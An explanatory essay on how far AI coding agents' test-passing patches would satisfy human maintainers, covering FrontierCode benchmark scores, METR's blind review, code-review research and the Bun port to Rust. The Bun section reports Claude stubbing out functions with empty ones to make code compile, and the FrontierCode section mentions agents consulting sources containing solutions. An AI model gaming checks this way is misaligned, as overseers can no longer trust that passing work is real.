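Both versions print the same thing today, so a test that compares output gives the same result for both. But if the project later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, and Opus 4.8 failed the task.

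The maintainer has a good point, since the purpose of the new function was to control all warnings from one place. But the example also supports the complaint about unequal conditions. A human contributor who made the same mistake could fix it after a single review comment and would probably have the patch merged the next day, whereas FrontierCode gives this patch the same score as one that deletes the logger.

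### The scores, version by version

Cognition published the first version on 8 June 2026, with results on the 100 hardest tasks (Main) and the 50 hardest of those (Diamond). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the next day. Scott Wu of Cognition announced that the model had more than doubled the previous best score on Diamond, and *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) gives its score on Main.

| FrontierCode 1.0, June 2026 | Diamond | Main |
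|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% |

Fable 5 also scored about 95% on SWE-bench Verified, which only runs tests. The tasks are different, so the difference between the scores isn't meaningful, but a model can clearly score near the maximum on an older, tests-only benchmark and still fail much of this one.

The next table uses figures from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) to compare later models on version 1.1, again on the Main tasks, and on version 2.0.

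| October 2026 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lower on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The changes in the best Main score across these tables, from 46.3% to 54.6% and then to 45.5%, don't mean much because the benchmark also changed. Version 1.1 changed the grading. According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a run now gets zero if the agent used the internet unfairly, for instance by consulting a source that contained the solution. Version 2.0 then introduced harder tasks.

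Comparisons within a version are sounder, and they support the claim that newer models do better. On version 1.0, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 12 points on Main, less than two weeks after Opus 4.8 came out. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that on version 1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.5% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.3%, while Cognition's own model rose from 42.0% to 50.0% in one generation. The October table is already a little old, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed two weeks later, on 9 November.

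### What version 2.0 added

The tasks in version 2.0 come from 55% more projects than those in 1.0 and have 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Cognition also put more emphasis on what it calls thoroughness criteria, which are unstated conditions for correctness that an agent could be expected to infer from the instructions and the codebase. In its first example, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, and a similar part has the same bug. In the shop, the issue might mention a faulty formula only in the product list, and a thorough agent would also fix the second copy used by the search results page.

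Extra blockers lower the scores even if the models are just as good at each one. If a model clears every blocker independently with the same probability, then 43% more blockers would reduce a pass rate of 54.6% to about 42%. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra, at 42.8%, also did slightly better than this calculation predicts. But Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, well below its predicted score of about 31%. The calculation is rough, since it treats scores as pass rates and assumes that 1.1 had as many blockers as 1.0. Still, it suggests that the two leading models met the new requirements about as well as the old ones, while a model only ten points behind on the earlier version did much worse on them. Developers may disagree about whether agents have become good because they are using different models.

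Some of the failed patches would presumably have been thorough enough to pass if the issue had said "check for the same bug elsewhere", so the lower scores on 2.0 could be read as showing how much short prompts hurt results. Cognition responds that users increasingly want agents to work alone, and that a good agent should make up for its user's blind spots. The company reports that models still struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints, which forces people to step in. A user would have to do much of the reviewer's thinking to list all of those constraints in advance.

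The standard may be higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, partly because audits kept finding subtle faults in the merged patches. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability in code the maintainers had accepted.

### Reasons for caution about the benchmark

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access to other companies' models through Devin and ranks its own model, SWE-2, on its own benchmark. SWE-2's ranking doesn't look flattering, though. It came third among the eight models in the full October table on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from, by about six points on both versions, so the training doesn't seem to have fitted it to the older tasks alone.

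The company keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading. This matters for its main accuracy claim, because the June post describes the same figure in two ways. At the top, Lu and colleagues claim an 81% lower rate of false positives (false passes) than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, they claim 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, which would include false fails. If a benchmark makes ten errors of each kind per hundred patches, cutting only the false passes by 81% leaves about 12 errors, while cutting all errors by 81% leaves about four.

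Even Cognition doesn't rely on scores alone. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer profile of Cognition, quotes Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, as saying "we trust no eval". Cognition has its best developers use each new model for a day of real work, then asks whether they would keep the code.

A more basic problem is that a FrontierCode score combines passing tests and being mergeable, so a higher score doesn't show that the gap between them is narrowing. If an older model passed the tests on 60 tasks out of 100 and produced 30 mergeable patches, and a newer one passed on 90 and produced 45, the share of mergeable patches would have risen by 15 points. But a maintainer would still reject half of the patches that passed. To show that the gap had shrunk, Cognition would have to publish how many of the patches that passed the hidden tests failed another blocker.

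### Have merge rates risen at all?

METR drew a gently rising line through the merge rates of the models it studied, but a critic replied that the rates looked flat from early 2025 onwards. The critic compared three descriptions of the data (a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and no change at all) by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its merge rate from the others. Assuming no change gave the most accurate predictions, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 10.8 for the step and about 11.4 for the rising line. The critic concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

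That conclusion is much too strong for data on five models. A sloping line requires estimating one more number than a flat one, which adds a lot of error with so few points. If the five points were evenly spaced, with errors of this size, the flat line would be expected to do better even if the true merge rate had risen by ten percentage points over the period. So the test can rule out a dramatic improvement, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still be useful.

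Some replies objected to the choice of models (three of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, one larger Opus and GPT-5), since a series of only each company's best models might have shown a clearer rise. Others pointed out that the study stopped just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many users noticed a jump in quality. The critic had expected this objection and answered that people had reported such jumps throughout 2025 without any effect on the measured rates. One reply partly agreed, suggesting that models improve in occasional leaps while the harness, the software that gives a model its context and tools, improves steadily. Another suspected that people's first submissions to open-source projects might do no better than 50% either.

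FrontierCode has since contradicted the broad claim of stagnation, because later models clearly beat earlier ones on the same tasks and criteria. But it uses criteria that maintainers wrote in advance, while METR asked maintainers to judge each patch, and the latest model it covered was Sonnet 4.5.

Merge rates on GitHub have not clearly filled that hole. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. When Fable 5 was available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other model upgrades in 2026, the share fell by 0.9 points. Both results are compatible with no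 change.

This result leaves open whether better models write more mergeable code. In a sample of 2,019 of the pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request was merged within half an hour. Before the upgrades, 94.5% were already merged within a week, so the rate had little room to rise. As Hua acknowledges, a merge here shows only that the developer considered the work finished, and if better models help mainly when someone else reviews the code, the study will underestimate their effect.

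Hua suspects that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. That would reconcile the result with METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had them all make the same program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The newer model helped a lot on this demanding task, but the task was scored by how fast the program ran.

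### Work that is hard to score

Much of what a maintainer wants is hard to score, so it matters for code review whether this kind of progress carries over to work without a clock or a test suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of November 2026, reports very fast progress on tasks whose answers can be checked. METR scores a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. In its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

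Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America describes two examples. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

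Writing a mergeable patch lies somewhere between these extremes. Much of it can be checked, and the maintainers who worked on FrontierCode turned much of the rest into criteria that a program or a language model can apply. But this took more than 40 hours per task, far more than a project could spend on an ordinary pull request, and maintainers have no such criteria for deciding whether a feature belongs in the project at all.

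## The view that human review is unreliable and automatic checks should do the work

A maintainer can ask for a revision only if somebody notices what is wrong with the patch, and people who hold the third view doubt that reviewers do this reliably. Their doubt has some support, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about a third of the golden patches their projects had once merged. Proponents of this view would put the effort into checks that a machine can repeat on every change.

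### What code review found before AI

The best results for human review come from a much more intensive process than most projects use today. Michael Fagan of IBM described it in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester studied the code separately, then met to go through it and record every error they found. The moderator later checked that the programmer had fixed them. Meetings lasted two hours at most, because people found fewer errors after that. In one business program, inspections found about four-fifths of all the errors found during development.

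Modern review is lighter, with usually one or two colleagues reading a patch in a web page when they have time. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied this practice at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the most common reason people gave for reviewing, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect, and most of those defects were small logic errors. Comments about improving working code were twice as common as comments about defects.

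Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, also at Microsoft, titled their 2015 paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. About 15% of the comments they considered pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about keeping the code maintainable.

The number does not fully support the title. If a reviewer leaves seven comments on each patch and one reports a real bug, review finds one bug per patch, which many teams would welcome. The share of comments that report bugs would also be low if the author and the tests had already removed most of them. To learn what reviewers miss, a researcher has to know which bugs were there, usually by planting them. Some evidence also favours review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older research and notes that several studies link participation in review to better software afterwards. It also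 notes that review takes a lot of concentration, and that the size and spread of a change affect how many defects people find.

### Lefkowitz's alternative

Glyph Lefkowitz, in *What Is Code Review For?*, argues that teams shouldn't rely on review to catch bugs. People overlook bugs they aren't looking for, stop seeing ones that keep recurring, and can't stay alert for long. Lefkowitz cites research suggesting nobody can concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time. Tests, linters and security scanners have none of these problems, so they should catch whatever they can.

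On this view, a reviewer who notices the same kind of bug a few times should treat it as a failure of the process and add an automatic check for it. Suppose the shop's reviewer finds a second paging function that goes wrong when the items exactly fill the last page. The reviewer adds a test that runs every paging function on exact multiples of the page size, instead of promising to look out for the next bug.

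Lefkowitz would prefer not to use language models for code, but thinks the argument applies to them even more strongly. A human colleague learns from comments, so a reviewer can gradually stop checking for mistakes the colleague no longer makes. A model retains nothing from the last review, and Lefkowitz thinks that giving it more and more written instructions doesn't work. That seems too pessimistic, since a single added sentence could help a lot in the SWE-Gym audit, though a long list of rules may well work less reliably.

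The scheme still needs somebody to notice the first few bugs. If reviewers never notice a certain kind of bug, they never write a check for it, and the developers learn about it from users.

### Why AI-written code may be harder to review

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis gives several reasons why such code is hard to review. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand usually get nowhere until they understand it. But reviewers can approve an AI-written patch that has already passed its tests while mistakenly believing that they understand it.

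People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In experiments Spinellis cites, students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Spinellis suspects the same is true of algorithms and software designs, and that inexperienced programmers are most at risk.

AI-written code may also give reviewers fewer clues to its mistakes. A person's mistakes have many causes, including tiredness and muddled thinking, and a colleague who thinks differently can often spot them. A language model produces likely sequences of text, so its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. Vivian Voss says reviewers used to look for signs of what a colleague had been thinking. A vague variable name might mean the author wasn't sure what it held, and a branch that handled an empty list but not a missing one showed what the author had considered. If the names in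 a model's code all sound confident, a reviewer loses those clues.

Finally, people tend to trust automated systems too much and check less, which is called automation bias. It makes them more likely to accept a wrong suggestion and less likely to notice what the system left out, such as a missing test.

Most of this argument relies on analogies with other tasks. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested part of it directly in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026). They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations who each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and varied which participants saw the labels. Participants looked at labelled code longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but their eye movements were about as thorough either way.

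So the label alone didn't make these reviewers careless. But the experiment couldn't test whether AI-written code looks deceptively plausible, because none of the code was AI-written. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many the reviewers found. They also mention an earlier experiment in which reviewers of patches labelled as machine-made shifted their attention from the code to the tests, which is risky if the same agent wrote both.

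### Experiments on what people miss

The most relevant experiment is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Each participant encountered correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, and code with a silent defect that passed the hidden checks run before merging. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they were.

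Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks. Others investigated further but never produced evidence that would have exposed the fault, and some saw the evidence but misread it. For example, rerunning the page-count function on 25 items would be a generic check. Running it on 30 would expose the fault, but only to someone who noticed that 4 was the wrong answer.

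The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described something similar. One checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another began checking again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

These results support automatic checks, since a failing test catches the fault it checks for and also shows a person where to look. The results are weaker evidence about maintainers, who know their codebase and usually review someone else's patch. The participants had asked the agent for the code themselves and may have wanted to finish.

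In an earlier experiment, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), paid contractors looked for bugs inserted into model-written code. They caught far fewer than either of two AI critics, even though the median contractor spent 50 minutes on a task. The paper attributes this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of the subject and the difficulty of the tasks. It also notes that the contractors don't represent the best that people can do. A maintainer reviewing familiar code has much smaller gaps in subject knowledge.

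### Whether reviewers get used to agents

If people relax after seeing good work, reviewers should become more lenient as they see more AI-written patches. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in 11,429 GitHub reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

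| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The pull requests hadn't become smaller. The approval rate for human-written ones in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments the most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems approves more patches and has less to comment on. Yu and colleagues also report that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. However, the median reviewer contributed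 only 17 reviews, and experience and date increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found that reviewers' behaviour changed, but their comments did not show the decline in language that habituation might be expected to cause. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% in early 2026. Both trends could be real if more patches are being reviewed but each reviewer is commenting less.

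Some patches are merged without a careful reading. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of those written by people.

### The changed word that caused an outage

In 2025, a one-word mistake took down the service of sketch.dev, which makes a coding agent. Bruce Schneier's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) summarises the company's account. A language model was refactoring the code (reorganising it without changing what it does) and replaced `break` with `continue` while moving a passage from one file to another.

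In a loop, `break` stops the repetition and `continue` starts the next round. The original code recorded an error and left the loop, but the new code recorded the error and started another round, repeatedly hitting the same error until the system crashed.

This mistake is hard for a reviewer to see. The standard display of a patch shows moved code as deleted lines in one file and new lines in another, without highlighting words that differ between them. The reviewer has to compare the two blocks word by word, which a simple program can do far more reliably than a person. People also rarely make this mistake, because they move code by cutting and pasting, whereas the model typed it out again.

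One reader of Schneier's post was surprised that the team had relied on manual review and suggested running the same automated tests on the old and new code. Another replied that developers often don't test how a program handles errors, because such tests can be more convoluted than the code. A test suite might not have prevented the outage, since only a test that triggered the error in question would have caught this fault. The same reader said the company's remedy was to give its agent a way to copy and paste, which removes the opportunity for the mistake, so no reviewer or test has to catch it.

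### The port of Bun

The rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, relied far more on automatic checks. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and many memory-management bugs, some of which Rust's compiler rejects. Sumner estimates that porting it to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude running at once did it in 11 days, using about $165,000 of computing at list prices. The patch added just over a million lines.

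Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate each pattern of Zig into Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. After a trial on three files, one copy of Claude translated each file, and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons the changes were wrong. Claude then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port when the whole suite passed on all six supported platforms, after checking that the tests really were running. On one platform, the suite made about 1.4 million individual checks.

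Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original, though not all million lines, and watched whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions and ran the process again. At one point, when asked to make the code compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

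### Why Bun was a favourable case

In a port, the old program is an unusually good test oracle because the new one only has to match it. Nobody has to decide what users want or whether a feature belongs in the project. Simon Willison's *8th July 2026* points out that Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same suite could check both versions. The tests also existed before the port, so Claude's misunderstandings couldn't have shaped them. Someone adding a new feature to Bun has none of these advantages.

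Even so, by 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Sumner explains that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original code passed an important operation to a function called `assert`, which checks that a result is as expected. The port used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which still ran the operation in developers' builds of Bun. But Rust removes the whole line, including the operation, from the version meant for users. As a result, some pages no longer updated properly when a developer edited them. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have approved the change.

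Another regression was easier to see. The port set the size of a block of storage to 64, while the original calculated a size of up to 2,048. That cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. A comment in the code described the 64 as a stand-in until a later phase. An attentive reader could have caught this without knowing any Rust, but it got past the AI reviewers and more than a million checks.

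Checking a port against the old program also treats the old program's mistakes as correct. The same part of the port contained an off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, complains about the quality of Bun's code before the port. Kelley created Zig and so has an interest in where the blame falls, but if the complaint is fair, matching the old behaviour was a modest standard.

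The port didn't reach a stable release until 20 August, when Bun (2026) published version 1.4. Critics of the port pointed to the delay and to a growing queue of unmerged work. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later put the project's total at over 5,000. These counts suggest that the team was producing patches much faster than it could decide what to do with them. They don't measure faults in the port, since many of the pull requests may fix old bugs or add features.

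### Depierre's opposite conclusion

Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, also starts from the premise that reviewers are unreliable, but reaches the opposite conclusion from Lefkowitz. When someone objects that language models make mistakes, their users tend to answer that they review everything, as they would an intern's work. If review can't catch the mistakes, that answer fails, and so does the case for using the tools.

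The argument rests on two limits that Depierre takes from research on human-written code. A review loses its effectiveness after about an hour, and few reviews faster than 400 lines an hour find many defects. Depierre guesses that most people can manage about two hour-long reviews a day. At that rate, a person can review about 800 lines a day, including tests and configuration files, however fast the model writes.

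At that rate, reviewing the million lines of the Bun port would take about 2,500 hours. One person reviewing for two hours a day would need about five years, which is longer than the three engineer-years Sumner estimated for writing it by hand. For this project, Depierre is right that thorough human review would have cancelled out the benefit. Sumner relied on other checks instead.

The limits matter less in everyday work. Few developers write 800 finished lines a day by hand, so one who reviewed that much AI-written code could still finish more than by writing it. Depierre's claim that review takes the same effort however good the models get is true only if people keep reading every line with the same care. A team whose agent was nearly always right might read closely only the parts where a mistake would be serious, but it would need to know which parts those are.

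Depierre also cites tentative evidence that people reviewing AI-written code find fewer defects but feel more confident that they found them all, and asks for more research. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, published a few months later, gives some support to the concern about reviewers' confidence. It doesn't settle the comparison with human-written code, because every participant worked with an agent.

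The two conclusions are compatible because each depends on what else checks the code. Lefkowitz's advice works where a project has an oracle as good as Bun's. But when a new feature has only a handful of tests, written by the same agent that wrote the feature, there may be no reliable automatic check, and a promise to review the code carefully is then about as weak as Depierre says.

### Understanding and accountability

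Many defenders of human review accept much of this but reply that catching bugs was never its only purpose. Lefkowitz agrees. On this view, review also lets a team pass on its habits and tools, and lets newcomers introduce better ones.

The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2025) wants reviewers to be able to trust an author's small decisions, as they would a long-standing senior colleague's, and spend their time updating their understanding of the system. A model without memory has to rediscover the system every time it runs, so the people on the team have to keep a shared idea of what the system should do. Human reviewers' comments suggest they use review for this. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also commented on understanding, testing and sharing knowledge.

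The other part of the reply is about responsibility. *Code Accountability* (2026) describes review as a way of establishing who answers for a change, with the author mainly accountable and the reviewers taking on a share. In flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, Davi Ottenheimer similarly argues that the right response to the sketch.dev outage was to hold people accountable rather than restrict the tool.

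Neither purpose requires a reviewer to find every bug, but both require somebody to have understood the change. An approval from someone who only skimmed it shows who approved the change but adds little understanding. Often no second person reviews the change at all. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects and found that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was lower for those with such signs, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For people running fleets of agents,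 however, the review rate fell below 30%.

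## How many test-passing patches maintainers would reject

A merged pull request on GitHub is poor evidence that an independent maintainer liked the patch, because often the only person who looked at it was the developer who ran the agent. METR got better evidence for its March 2026 study by paying maintainers to review patches without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one.

### METR's blind review

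METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a test runner). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from earlier benchmark runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated grader.

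The researchers uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood before the fix. They asked the maintainers to review it like a real pull request and either accept it or request changes. The maintainers also gave their main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. They also recorded how long each review took, but the write-up gives no results for this.

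Each maintainer saw several patches for the same issue, which could have made them harsher or more lenient over time. The reviews came in waves, with no issue appearing twice in a wave, and METR found no sign that acceptance changed from one wave to the next.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches, which the projects had merged years before, mixed in with the AI-written ones. They accepted only 68% of the golden patches. On average, they rated the golden patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable, so they didn't think the rejected ones were bad. But maintainers disagree about finishing touches, and a project's standards change over time.

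### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

METR therefore divides the agents' acceptance rates by the golden patches' rate of 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The grader's scores stay the same because every golden patch passes it.

On average, the five models passed the grader 56% of the time (265 of 475 attempts). The maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points lower, at about 21%. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives about 31%, which reduces the gap to about 25 points. METR's exact figure for the adjusted gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

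If 56% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted 21% of all attempts, they accepted about 38% of the passing patches and rejected 62%. That rejection rate is different from the 35-point gap between the two scores. Maintainers also rejected 32% of the golden patches. Dividing 38% by the 68% acceptance rate for golden patches adjusts for this and gives an acceptance rate of 56% for passing patches. The remaining 44% is the "roughly half" in the study's headline.

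Dividing by the golden baseline works well if maintainers reject about a third of good patches more or less at random and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the adjustment makes the agents look better than they are. Suppose maintainers accept one bad patch in ten, and g is the share of passing patches that are good. Then 0.68g + 0.10(1 − g) = 0.38, so g is 48% and maintainers should reject the other 52%.

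The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. Across that range, the adjusted rejection rate would rise from 31% to 53%, before accounting for the study's other limits.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch succeeds if the maintainer thinks it is more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the golden patches met this standard, and the published gap on it implies that only about 57% of the agents' passing patches did. Many of the rejected patches therefore needed more than minor fixes.

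### Patches that failed the grader

To compare the two scores, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. This seemed reasonable because OpenAI had tried to remove tasks whose tests reject valid fixes. To check the assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues. Only one issue (3.7%) had a valid patch that the grader had rejected, and correcting for this hardly changed the results.

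The check was small, though, and the researchers hadn't chosen the patches at random. One issue out of 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. There are also other reasons to expect some unfair failures. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, and OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

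If maintainers would accept 19% of the failing patches, their overall acceptance rate would rise by about eight points, and the unadjusted gap would fall from 35 points to 27. The share of *passing* patches that they reject would not change.

### Whether the gap is growing

Maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than the grader's scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year after adjustment. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Without GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the gap seemed to shrink. METR calls the trend weak evidence, which may still overstate its strength.

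The difference in level is much clearer, and it looks dramatic when the researchers express it as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed | Horizon by grader | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
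| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

A moderate drop in success can shorten the horizon this much because success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so lowering the whole curve makes it cross 50% at a much shorter task. The exact horizons aren't reliable, since SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length and the human times are rough estimates. METR concludes only that the grader makes the horizons look much too long.

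### What could make the estimate too high or too low

Some of the study's conditions favoured the agents. Nobody had told the agents to include proper tests, so METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones. The researchers also deleted debugging files the agents had left behind. Maintainers would presumably have rejected more patches if they had seen the unedited versions and applied their usual rules about tests.

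The limit of one attempt, which the agents' defenders object to, worked against the agents and probably had a larger effect. The 44% covers only first submissions, so it doesn't measure how many patches a maintainer would still reject after a round or two of comments. METR itself thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems.

The lack of continuous integration could have raised or lowered the number of rejections. The maintainers couldn't see test or linter results, because the services no longer worked on such old versions of the code, but the researchers told them the patches had passed an automated grader. A full set of checks might have exposed faults the maintainers missed. But in ordinary work an agent can see linter warnings and fix them before anyone reviews the patch, so some of the rejections over style would not have happened.

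The issues are old, and judging old code by current standards probably made maintainers stricter with both golden and AI-written patches, but the adjustment allows for that. A bigger worry is that a maintainer might recognise a golden patch, since it is already in the project. If recognition had raised the baseline from 60% to 68%, the true adjusted rejection rate would be 37%. Maintainers might also have guessed from the style that a model wrote some of the other patches.

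Three projects are too few to say much about open-source software in general. The adjusted gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether pytest's larger gap reflects the project's standards or one strict maintainer. The tasks don't seem unusual, since the models passed the grader about as often on these three projects as on all twelve.

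Judging by FrontierCode, maintainers would probably reject fewer passing patches from models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with those models. The critic who thought merge rates were flat also complained about this gap in Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*.

### The smaller study from August 2025

METR had run a similar study in August 2025, with larger tasks and worse results. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 issues from two big open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

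The agent's patches passed the hidden tests 38% of the time (±19 points). The researchers read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as submitted.

Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had problems with formatting, linting or types. Two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code, and one didn't correctly do what the issue asked. Apart from incorrect functionality, the 11 patches that failed the tests had much the same problems at similar rates.

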